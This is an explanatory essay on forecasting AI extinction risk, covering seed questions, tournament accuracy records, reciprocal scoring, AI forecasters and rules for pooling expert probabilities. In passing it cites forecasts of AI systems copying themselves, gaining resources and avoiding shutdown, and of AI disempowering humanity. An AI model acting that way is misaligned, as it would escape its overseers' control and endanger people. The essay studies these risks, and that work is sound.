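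Seed questions could still be useful if overconfidence is a stable habit. Someone who gives ranges that are too narrow for Iceland's glaciers probably does the same for Antarctica, so excluding her would improve the forecast. But an expert can know exactly how reliable glacier measurements are and still misunderstand how ice cliffs fail. If all the highest scorers share that misunderstanding, weighting will narrow the combined forecast without making it more accurate.

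The 2019 panel's forecasts for 2050 will be the first that anyone can check against measured sea level rise. But this will be a weak test, because the 90% range for the ice sheets' contribution in the hotter scenario is 1 to 38 cm.

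## Is there a track record for weighting forecasts of AI extinction?

No track record shows whose forecasts of AI extinction deserve more weight. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions with known answers, and accurate forecasters gave similar estimates of long-run risk to inaccurate ones. Even with ideal test questions, it would take dozens of comparable events to tell whether the experts' estimate of 3% or the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% was closer to the truth.

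### What seed questions would have to test

Performance weighting needs seed questions that resolve soon and test the same skill as the extinction forecast. Researchers studying ice sheets could ask experts about glaciers, a closely related subject. Questions about AI that resolve soon tend to concern benchmark scores or company revenue, but an extinction forecast also depends on whether AI systems come to seek power, how governments react and how hard it is to kill everyone.

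Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) treat this tension between rigour and relevance as a central problem in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They suggest asking clusters of short-run questions, each closely linked to the long-run outcome but only loosely to the others, so that every question adds new information. But nobody can measure how closely a question is linked to extinction, and the simplest clusters rely on informed people's hunches.

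The classical model also has the wrong format. It scores the percentiles that experts give for a quantity, but extinction either happens or doesn't. An analyst could turn it into a quantity by asking how many people AI will kill by 2100. But for any expert who puts extinction below 5%, the death of everyone lies beyond her 95th percentile, so an expert who gives extinction a 3% chance and one who gives it a one-in-a-million chance could state the same three percentiles and get the same score.

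A more natural adaptation is to ask yes-or-no seed questions and check each expert's calibration. This tests the right kind of forecast, but it requires a great many questions when the probabilities are low.

Crowds of forecasters have a long record on other subjects but no comparable record on AI. *The knowability of the future* found that prediction markets' probabilities were well calibrated overall across about a million settled contracts, at horizons from hours to years. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) adds that forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically too high or too low. For AI, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found too few resolved forecasts to check the calibration of predictions about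 when AI will match people at most work. Those predictions are much easier to test than extinction forecasts.

### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts and found that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

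Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly.

This complicates performance weighting. If an analyst entered the no-change rule as an extra expert, it would receive at least as much weight as a typical participant, and its forecast for extinction would be zero. People who expect little to happen score well on questions about unlikely events that never happened. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether to expect little to happen, so weighting experts by their scores on such questions would favour one side without testing its reasons.

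Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between groups did. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend.

The institute also divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. There is therefore little reason to expect that weighting participants by accuracy would raise or lower the estimate of extinction risk. But this was a weak test of whether skill matters, because participants had similar scores on only 38 questions. Luck probably accounts for much of the difference between their scores and could hide a modest link between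 skill and estimated risk.

### The record on AI progress

Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on four tests.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
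| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | – |

Each ratio measures how strongly a result favours the experts' forecasts. The four results are closely related, because language models improved faster than expected at all of these tasks. If they amount to a single surprise, someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress should now favour the experts by between about 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If they were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1. Choosing these four questions after seeing the answers may exaggerate the experts' lead, although an analyst interested in AI would probably have chosen them in advance.

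Underestimating progress on AI benchmarks doesn't mean that superforecasters also underestimated extinction risk. An extinction forecast combines the chance that AI becomes powerful enough to kill everyone with the chance that it then does, and benchmarks test only the first part. Both sides in the 2023 adversarial collaboration expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow, which benchmarks don't directly test.

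A defender of the inference can reply that faster progress is more dangerous. The median expert on LEAP, the institute's standing panel, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. Suppose a superforecaster was certain of slow progress in 2022, is now certain of rapid progress, and raises her extinction forecast fivefold as well. Her forecast would go from 0.38% to 1.9%, still below the experts' 3%. The experts should also raise their forecast, because they were surprised too. Misjudging the pace of AI could therefore explain part of the eightfold gap, but probably not all of it.

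Forecasts of climate technology weaken the inference further. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected more technological change than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate. Their greater accuracy on AI may come from knowing the field, or from a general tendency to expect change that happened to be right in this case. Different experts answered in each field, so the results can't show which explanation is correct.

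### More recent forecasts

Superforecasters no longer expect slower AI progress than experts do. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster on the LEAP panel expected AI to succeed by 2028 on 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, and the median expert expected this by 2030. Assuming a majority of the panel agrees before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, the median superforecaster expects that agreement in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

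These experts include economists and policy specialists, so they differ as a group from the AI specialists of 2022. Even so, giving superforecasters less weight today because of the 2022 results would penalise them for a view they have since dropped.

Superforecasters and experts may still be underestimating how fast AI is improving. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI model could do tasks of about 1.5 hours with an 80% success rate. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.5 hours from superforecasters and 3.4 hours from experts. Before the survey closed in May, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

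People who are very worried about AI also have a short track record. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scored the forecasts for 2025 that 421 people made in a survey by the website AI Digest. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better than people would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
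|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

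The median forecast was very close on two of the five benchmarks and 20 points too low on the hacking test. It was much less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. It was about half the true figure for revenue and about three times the true figure for public concern. OpenAI also raised its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, an outcome to which the median forecast had assigned only a 30% chance.

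An extinction forecast depends heavily on effects outside the laboratory, so the good benchmark results are weak evidence about the group's fears. The survey also had no comparison group of committed sceptics. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

A forecasting question's resolution criteria can keep it open long after the event that people had in mind. LEAP asked whether AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives median forecasts of 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the prize problems,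 found while working with the company's model Claude.

The question still has no official answer. The institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding the prize, and in the one earlier case it took seven. Five mathematicians would also have to agree that the AI's part "likely could not have been produced without the AI", and on the same day other mathematicians announced a human-only proof of a more general statement. The answer won't help anyone choose between the groups, because their forecasts were the same.

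### How many events would settle it?

Suppose one forecaster gives each of many independent events a 3% chance, and another gives each a 0.38% chance. Someone who initially trusts the two equally wants to see enough outcomes to favour one by 20 to 1.

Each event that happens multiplies the odds in favour of the 3% forecaster by 0.03/0.0038, or 7.9, and each event that doesn't happen multiplies them by 0.97/0.9962, or 0.974. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each event that happens adds 2.066 to the 3% forecaster's score and each one that doesn't subtracts 0.0267.

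If 3% is right, the average change per event is

0.03 × 2.066 − 0.97 × 0.0267 = 0.0361

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a score of ln 20, or 2.996. Reaching it takes about 2.996/0.0361 = 83 events on average. If 0.38% is right, the score moves towards the second forecaster by

0.9962 × 0.0267 − 0.0038 × 2.066 = 0.0187

per event, and it takes about 160 events.

These are averages, so any one record could mislead by chance. If 3% is right, there is still an 8% chance that none of the first 83 events happens, and the record would then favour the wrong forecaster by about 9 to 1.

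The same calculation works for other disagreements. The table adds the final medians from the adversarial collaboration, and a comparison between the median superforecaster and someone whose forecast is one in a million.

| Forecasts compared | Events needed if the higher is right | Events needed if the lower is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 0.12% | 4 | 14 |
| 3% and 0.38% | 83 | 160 |
| 0.38% and one in a million | 109 | 789 |

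The widest disagreement in percentage points, between the concerned group and the sceptics, would be the quickest to settle. It would take only four to 14 events, so the main difficulty is finding any that are comparable. The two sides would have to differ on these events as much as they do on extinction, and for the same reasons. The events would also have to be independent, and most AI questions aren't, because one unexpected advance can settle several at once.

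Ordinary questions have a similar problem. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one, and the tournament has so far produced 38.

### Scoring people on other people's forecasts

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. In their method, reciprocal scoring, organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the median of the other team's answers. Organisers can then score the teams within days, even on a question about 2050.

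The method is meant to reward honesty. If each team expects the other to study the question and look for the truth, its best prediction of the other's answer is its own best estimate, and neither team would gain by changing its answer alone. But both teams could settle on a well-known number, such as Toby Ord's one in ten, and score perfectly without studying the question. Organisers therefore have to make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive.

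Karger and colleagues call such scores a "silver standard". They would trust the scores only where using them reduces noise or bias in people's estimates, or helps predict checkable outcomes. They report that forecasters who predict each other's forecasts well also tend to predict events well, at least in the short run.

A high score shows that someone understands what other good forecasters believe, but it can't reveal a mistake they all share. Suppose the risk is really 10% and everyone on the other team believes it is 0.4%. A forecaster who knows both figures will get the best score by answering 0.4%. Organisers also choose the teams for their accuracy on short-run questions, so the method relies on that skill carrying over to forecasts of extinction.

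In the 2022 tournament, the experts who best predicted others' forecasts gave far lower estimates of extinction risk than those who predicted them worst. Giving the best predictors more weight would sharply lower the combined estimate, but nobody knows whether that would make it more accurate.

### Conditional questions

The adversarial collaboration relied on conditional questions, in which people forecast whether a near-term event would happen and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did and if it did not. Once it is clear whether the event happened, an analyst can score the first forecast but not the two conditional ones.

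For example, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that evaluators would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown, and the median sceptic gave 1%. A positive finding would favour the concerned group by 25 to 1 on that question. The concerned group would then put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25% and the sceptics would put it at 1%, but the finding would not show which estimate was closer to the truth. An analyst who gave the concerned group more weight on the catastrophe would be assuming that people who foresee dangerous abilities also foresee their consequences.

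Conditional questions test whether people keep to their own reasoning. If a sceptic said that a positive finding would raise her estimate to 1%, but she still says 0.1% after hearing of one, either her earlier answer was careless or she has found a new reason for doubt. Knowing this helps in judging her forecasts, but even if she had revised her estimate exactly as promised, it could have been wrong both before and after.

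### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast short-run events about as well as the best human forecasters. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a regular contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. In summer 2026 the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (*p* = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Adding more bots made the bot team worse, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

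A second test, ForecastBench, supports the same conclusion. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, and in July 2026 the best systems were statistically level with the superforecasters' median. But the Forecasting Research Institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and has extrapolated since then, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

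Some of this skill may come from following market prices. For its market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price on a prediction market. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters' median and the best AI system, and found that none reliably beat the price they had been given. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that an AI anchored to market prices will follow the market even when the market overreacts. Good Judgment certifies superforecasters, so it has an interest in how they compare with AI, but its point matters for forecasts of extinction, which have no reliable market price to follow.

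The questions are also very different from questions about extinction. In spring 2026, Metaculus asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by March. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that scores depend on how hard the questions are, so they can rank forecasters but can't place them on an absolute scale. An AI system that matches superforecasters on car deliveries may be just as unreliable as they are on questions about 2100.

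AI forecasters could still help because they can make careful forecasts on thousands of rare events, which no person can do. Researchers could use these forecasts to test whether any method separates 3% risks from 0.38% risks on questions that resolve. Success would validate the system on those questions, but whether it also works for extinction would remain a matter of judgement.

Another proposal uses AI models in place of a panel of experts. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, gave one model five expert roles, such as a malware analyst and a defensive security specialist. Each simulated expert gave an estimate and reasons for it. In the full procedure, a simulated mediator summarised the answers, and the simulated experts then revised their answers.

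Nobody can observe the risks Lorenz and Fritz want to estimate, so they tested the method on similar quantities with known answers. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a hacking benchmark and asked models to estimate it, given the other agents' results. For the two strongest models, estimates correlated with true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 across three benchmarks. Their average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the other agents' average. When the researchers withheld the names of the agents and the benchmark, the estimates became little better than noise, so the models had been using that information and not just the pattern of numbers.

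The simulated experts' stated uncertainty was less reliable. Their ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Discussion also made the panel look more certain than it should have. On one set of questions, it reduced the average difference between experts with different roles on the same model from 2.4 points to 0.5. Switching to a different model still moved the answers by 4.4 points. A panel of five roles on one model is therefore much closer to one expert than to five.

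Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the 2019 ice-sheet study, pooling the simulated experts with equal weights. For 2050 in the hotter scenario, both models gave a median sea-level rise of about 65 mm, roughly half the human panel's 120 mm. For 2300, the models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. In all three of the human studies they repeated, the AI panels' forecasts stayed close to the human ones near known baselines and diverged on longer extrapolations. Lorenz and Fritz describe their tests as partial validation and say none can give final proof.

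Their tests support using AI panels to estimate quantities close to ones that somebody has measured, and extinction by 2100 is very far from any of those. Agreement with human experts would add little support, because the models' training data probably include the surveys that researchers would use for the comparison.

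## What does each way of combining the estimates give?

In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' final median estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. No track record shows which group deserves more weight, so equal weights may look like the neutral choice. With equal weights, three common rules for combining the estimates give 10.1%, 1.7% and 0.23%. The first two come from the simplest rules and still differ about sixfold.

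### The rules

The median is the middle estimate when they are sorted. With two estimates, 0.12% and 20%, it is the midpoint, 10.1%. For the collaboration's 22 participants it was about 2.2%. The median depends heavily on how many people from each camp take part. If two people say 0.12% and one says 20%, the median is 0.12%, but if one of the two switches to 20%, it becomes 20%.

The linear pool is the ordinary average of the probabilities:

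*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

Here *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the estimates, and the weights *w* add up to 1. With equal weights, the result is (0.12% + 20%)/2, or 10.1%.

The logarithmic pool averages odds by multiplying them. A probability of 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 832, and 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The square root of 832 × 4 is 57.7, so the pooled odds are 1 to 57.7, a probability of 1.7%. With weights, it is easier to average the logarithms of the odds:

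*L* = *w*₁ ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) + *w*₂ ln(*p*₂/(1 − *p*₂)) + …

and then turn *L* back into a probability, *P* = 1/(1 + e^−*L*).

Extremising pushes a pooled forecast away from 50%, usually by multiplying its log-odds, *L*, by a factor greater than 1. The two estimates have log-odds of −6.72 and −1.39, which average −4.06. Multiplying that average by 1.5 gives −6.08, which is a probability of 0.23%.

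| Rule | Equal weights | 90% of weight on 0.12% | 90% of weight on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 10.1% | 2.1% | 18.0% |
| Logarithmic pool | 1.7% | 0.2% | 12.8% |
| Logarithmic pool, extremised by 1.5 | 0.23% | 0.009% | 5.3% |

With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives an estimate of 1.7%. A linear pool gives the same estimate only if the sceptics get 92% of the weight. So a report that carefully justified its weights but picked its pooling rule out of habit would leave about half of the decision unexplained.

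The extremised figure, 0.009%, is less than a tenth of the lower of the two estimates. Extremising can therefore give a probability far more extreme than any expert's, which may be right or absurd depending on what the experts know.

### The properties behind each rule

One argument for the linear pool is that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities people assign to that event. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, call this eventwise independence. They cite a proof that, when there are more than two possible outcomes, only linear pools have this property and also keep any opinion everyone shares.

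If a pooling rule has eventwise independence, whoever writes the questions can't change the answer by adding new ones. The logarithmic pool lacks this property. Suppose the person at 0.12% divides the remaining probability into 0.88% for a lesser disaster and 99% for a good outcome, while the person at 20% gives 40% to each. Pooling all three outcomes logarithmically puts the catastrophe at 2.2%, up from 1.7% when the only alternative was "no catastrophe", even though neither person has changed their estimate of the catastrophe. The linear pool gives 10.1% in both cases.

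The logarithmic pool has a different advantage, which statisticians call external Bayesianity. If everyone sees the same new evidence and agrees how strongly it supports each outcome, the result is the same whether they update their individual estimates and then pool them, or pool first and then update the pooled estimate.

Suppose evaluators publish a finding that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Everyone's odds rise tenfold, so 0.12% becomes 1.2% and 20% becomes 71.4%. The logarithmic pool gives 14.8% whether people update before or after pooling. The linear pool gives 36.3% if they update first and 52.8% if they pool first. Dietrich and List point out that a rule whose result depends on this order lets someone influence the group's opinion by choosing when to release information.

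A defender of the linear pool can answer that the finding is also evidence about the experts. The person at 20% thought the finding 2.8 times as likely as the person at 0.12% did, and so deserves more weight once it appears. If the analyst raises that person's weight from 50% to about 73%, the linear pool gives 52.8% whether the analyst pools the estimates before or after updating on the finding. This seems a good answer in principle, but it requires the analyst to keep revising the weights and to know how probable each expert thought the evidence was.

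No rule has all of these properties. Eventwise independence and respect for unanimous opinions together force the analyst to use a linear pool, and a linear pool with fixed weights is externally Bayesian only if one person gets all the weight. Some other attractive features are out of reach for every rule discussed here. If each expert thinks two events are unrelated, for example, the pooled probabilities may still make them look related. (Dietrich and List doubt that a good rule must avoid this, since some of those judgements may be accidental.)

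Also, if the linear pool gives an expert different weights on different events, the pooled probabilities may not add up as probabilities must. This is awkward for AI extinction risk, where one might want to give engineers more weight on what AI will be able to do and epidemiologists more weight on whether a disease could kill everyone.

Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, accept that no single strategy suits every occasion and suggest choosing one to fit the purpose. Summarizing a committee's views fairly is a different purpose from making the most accurate possible forecast. Dietrich and List think the linear pool can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of making the best use of evidence.

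### Shared evidence, copied opinions and extremising

Extremising makes sense when experts have separate evidence pointing in the same direction. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start. Someone who sees the coin land heads once should put the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds. If two experts have each seen a different toss land heads, both will say two thirds. Any average of their answers is also two thirds, which is too low because the two tosses together justify three quarters.

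If both experts saw the same toss, two thirds is correct. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) concludes more generally that averaging suits heavily overlapping evidence, while separate evidence calls for something closer to addition. In the coin example, the right extremising factor is exactly 1 for the same toss. For different tosses it is about 1.6, which turns odds of 2 to 1 into 3 to 1.

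Dietrich and List propose multiplicative pooling for experts whose evidence is entirely private. In the simplest form of this method, the analyst multiplies the experts' odds and doesn't take a root afterwards. For 0.12% and 20%, this gives odds of 1 to 3,329, or 0.03%. This is the same as extremising the logarithmic pool by a factor of two, the number of experts. So for this pair, a factor of 1 treats the evidence as entirely shared and a factor of 2 treats it as entirely private.

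Evidence about AI extinction is much closer to the first case, because forecasters mostly rely on the same few arguments and sometimes on each other's published estimates. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) found that the more information experts share, the less extreme the best combined forecast is, and the more often the analyst should pull the average back towards the starting point, which is called anti-extremising. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) is more favourable to extremising. In its model, if experts have different amounts of information, a pool similar to the logarithmic one needs extremising more often than not, though extremising may make any given forecast worse.

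Even without extremising, copying skews the combined estimate because it gives the original opinion extra weight. Suppose one person says 0.12%, another says 20%, and three more adopt the 20% without looking into it. With equal weights, the linear pool rises from 10.1% to 16.0% and the logarithmic pool from 1.7% to 7.9%, although nobody has learned anything. Anyone who then extremised the result would be treating the three copies as further confirmation. The obvious remedy is to ask people where their number came from and count each source once. Surveys of extinction risk rarely collect this information, and many respondents may not know it.

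Pushing forecasts away from 50% works in the coin example because 50% is what a person should believe before seeing any toss. More generally, an analyst should push the pooled forecast away from the experts' shared starting point, or prior. If the prior for AI catastrophe is 5%, a factor of 1.5 lowers the pooled 1.7% to 1.0%. If the prior is 0.1%, because catastrophes on this scale are extremely rare, the experts' evidence has raised their estimates, and the same factor lifts 1.7% to 6.7%. The usual formula gives 0.23% only because it assumes a prior of 50%. People disagree about the prior for extinction almost as much as they disagree about the risk, so extremising can't be a neutral correction here and is probably best left out.

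### Which rule forecasts best?

On ordinary questions, logarithmic pools have usually beaten linear ones by a small margin, and moderate extremising has usually helped. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* calls logarithmic pooling followed by extremising a state-of-the-art method. In a 2014 test by Ville Satopää and colleagues, with about 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions, this method had the best Brier score. The plain logarithmic pool did worse than some more complex methods but better than the linear pool and the median.

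Results from 899 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus show a similar pattern. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Rule | All forecasts count equally | Recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Logarithmic pool, extremised by about 1.5 | 0.126 | 0.111 |

On these questions, giving more weight to recent forecasts improved every rule by more than switching from the linear to the logarithmic pool did.

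The gain from extremising is less secure than it looks in the table, because the factor of about 1.5 was chosen using the questions' known outcomes. In an earlier comparison on Metaculus questions, a factor of 2.5 worsened the logarithmic score, which penalises confident errors severely. Metaculus forecasters were also underconfident in the site's early years. Underconfidence favours any rule that produces more extreme forecasts, and the logarithmic pool usually produces more extreme forecasts than the linear one. If forecasters of AI extinction are overconfident, the ranking could reverse.

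It is doubtful whether these results carry over to probabilities near zero. When all the forecasts lie between 10% and 90%, the two pools usually differ by less than three percentage points, so ordinary questions are rarely a good test of which pool is better. About 36% of the Metaculus questions resolved "yes", so the events were not rare overall. The Brier score also barely distinguishes 1% from 0.01%, so a rule could be badly wrong about rare events and still rank first.

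It seems feasible to run a more relevant test by collecting resolved questions on which one camp had said roughly 0.12% and another roughly 20%, and counting how often the events happened. If the true rate were 10.1%, it would take about 30 independent questions on average to favour that figure over 1.7% by 20 to 1. If the true rate were 1.7%, it would take about 50 to favour 1.7% by the same margin. Large forecasting sites may already have enough such questions. The result would be better evidence than anything in the table because it would show which pooling method works when informed people disagree this much about ordinary events, though extinction might still be a special case.

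### The case against pooling

Some critics think analysts should often not combine such estimates, because when experts hold different models of how the world works, the average may represent nobody's view. Keith (1996) made this argument about climate forecasts in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, and Granger Morgan, who had surveyed climate experts with Keith, made it again in 2014.

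The adversarial collaboration fits this description well, because the two groups hold different worldviews and a risk of 10.1% doesn't follow from either. That figure also depends on who was invited, since adding ten more safety researchers to the panel would raise the average even if they brought no new arguments. The share of experts who hold a theory is a poor measure of how likely it is to be true.

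One alternative is to report a range. Elkin and Pettigrew describe methods that turn estimates of 20% and 40% into the interval from 20% to 40%, and the same approach would give 0.12% to 20% here. The range shows the disagreement and doesn't require anyone to choose weights. But it would be just as wide if a hundred experts said 0.12% and only one said 20%.

The usual reply is that a decision needs some weighting, whether or not anyone writes it down. Suppose a safeguard would remove the risk completely and would cost 5% as much as the catastrophe. It is worth buying on the concerned group's figure but not on the sceptics'. For a minister who thinks each group is equally likely to be right, the expected loss without the safeguard is 10.1% of the cost of the catastrophe, so the safeguard is worth buying. A minister who cares only about expected loss and refuses to buy is acting as though the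 concerned group had less than about a 25% chance of being right, even if the minister never chose a weight.

In this example the loss is proportional to the probability, so the expected loss follows the linear pool exactly. The logarithmic pool's 1.7% would lead the minister to reject the safeguard, and the median could too. If 60 advisers say 0.12% and 40 say 20%, the median is 0.12%. It would stay there even if all 40 raised their estimates to 90%, so a minister who saw only the median would not learn that a large minority of advisers expected disaster. The mean would rise from 8.1% to 36%.

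This does not prove that the linear pool is always right, because the minister's reasoning assumes that one of the two groups has the correct probability and that nobody knows which. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay that favours the linear pool, uses a similar case, in which one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and you have no idea whom to trust. The linear pool gives 5.5% and the logarithmic pool 3.2%. If you think one of the experts is right, 5.5% follows from the rules of probability. But if both have weighed all the evidence, including each other's arguments, and their numbers are noisy estimates of the same quantity, a figure in between may be better than either, and the logarithmic pool is a reasonable way to find it.

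The first description seems to fit people with rival models better, so the linear pool is the better default for decisions about AI catastrophe. Keith and Morgan's objection still applies to publishing only the pooled estimate. A minister who sees both groups' estimates can work out whether the choice depends on which group is right, as it clearly does in the example.

Even the linear pool can mislead when the loss isn't proportional to the probability. Suppose two equally likely models put the risk of extinction at 1% and 0.01% a year. Humanity's expected survival is 100 years under the first model and 10,000 under the second, for an average of 5,050. Averaging the two risks first would instead give 0.505% a year and an expected survival of 198 years. It is safer to work out the consequences of each model separately and then average those.

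### The "Dissolving AI Risk" argument

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* shows how much these choices can matter when an estimate has several steps. The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund whose own central estimate of the risk was 15%. The essay's headline estimate was a 1.6% chance that out-of-control AI permanently disempowers humanity, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence.

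The essay's survey covered 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Respondents gave a probability for each of six steps adapted from Joseph Carlsmith's report, assuming that the earlier steps had happened. One step was that safe AI would be much harder to build than unsafe AI. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%, close to the 23.2% that respondents gave when asked for the overall risk directly.

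The author then ran a simulation 5,000 times. Each run picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, so it could combine different people's answers, and then multiplied the six together. Just over half of the results were below 3%, because one very low answer is enough to make the whole product small. About 5% were 50% or higher. The author concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world but might live in a very dangerous one.

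The lopsided distribution is a useful finding, but the fall to 1.6% comes largely from the choice of average. The simple mean of the simulated results was about 9.6%, while their logarithmic pool was 1.6%. Random sampling can't lower the mean by itself, because the mean of the products of independent draws equals the product of their means. The earlier 18.7% was higher because the author averaged the answers to each step by their odds, which can give a higher figure than a plain mean when most people think a step is likely.

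Critics replied that the probability to bet on is 9.6%, not 1.6%. If we might live in either a safe world or a dangerous one, the overall probability of disaster is the mean across those worlds. The author weakly preferred averaging odds but didn't defend that preference strongly, and maintained that the distribution mattered more than any single figure.

Critics also objected to mixing different people's answers. Suppose one person gives 90% to each of the six steps and another gives 30%. Their overall estimates are 53% and 0.07%, with a mean of 27%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the mean to 4.7%, because only one run in 64 takes all six answers from the first person. If that person's high answers all come from a single belief, such as that AI will be very hard to control, the mixed runs describe worlds that neither person believes in.

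Correlations between respondents' answers to different steps were mostly weak, but keeping each person's six answers together still raised the simple mean from 9.6% to 17.3% and the logarithmic pool from 1.6% to 2.3%. The same 42 questionnaires can therefore support any of these four figures.

Another objection is that the six-step model may leave out other routes to disaster. A model tends to produce low estimates of risk if disaster requires everything to go wrong, and would tend to produce high ones if avoiding disaster required everything to go right.

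The essay's practical advice is better supported than its headline. If most of the probability lies in worlds that are either fairly safe or very dangerous, it is worth trying to find out which kind ours is. In the simulation, one of the steps that best separated safe worlds from dangerous ones was whether AI that had gained some power could go on to disempower nearly everyone. The average estimate for that step was 57% among all respondents and 76% among self-described experts, the widest gap between the two groups on any of the six steps.

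## Should experts give a probability at all?

Experts who have an estimate of AI extinction risk should probably give it, as long as they also explain where it comes from and how weak the evidence is. The best argument against giving an estimate is that nobody can justify such a number to the people whose lives a policy would affect. That is a good reason not to base restrictive laws on a survey median. But a government that ignores every estimate still has to act as though the risk were large or small.

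### The case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, start from the premise that a government limiting people's freedom should have reasons they could accept. If it stops companies from releasing AI models openly because a forecaster put the risk of extinction at 10%, it has to be able to explain the 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster could justify that number only by induction, by deduction or by asking people to trust her judgement.

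Induction means estimating from past cases, as car insurers do with accident records. It works when the past cases resemble the new one. For AI extinction, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these can be used to estimate how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

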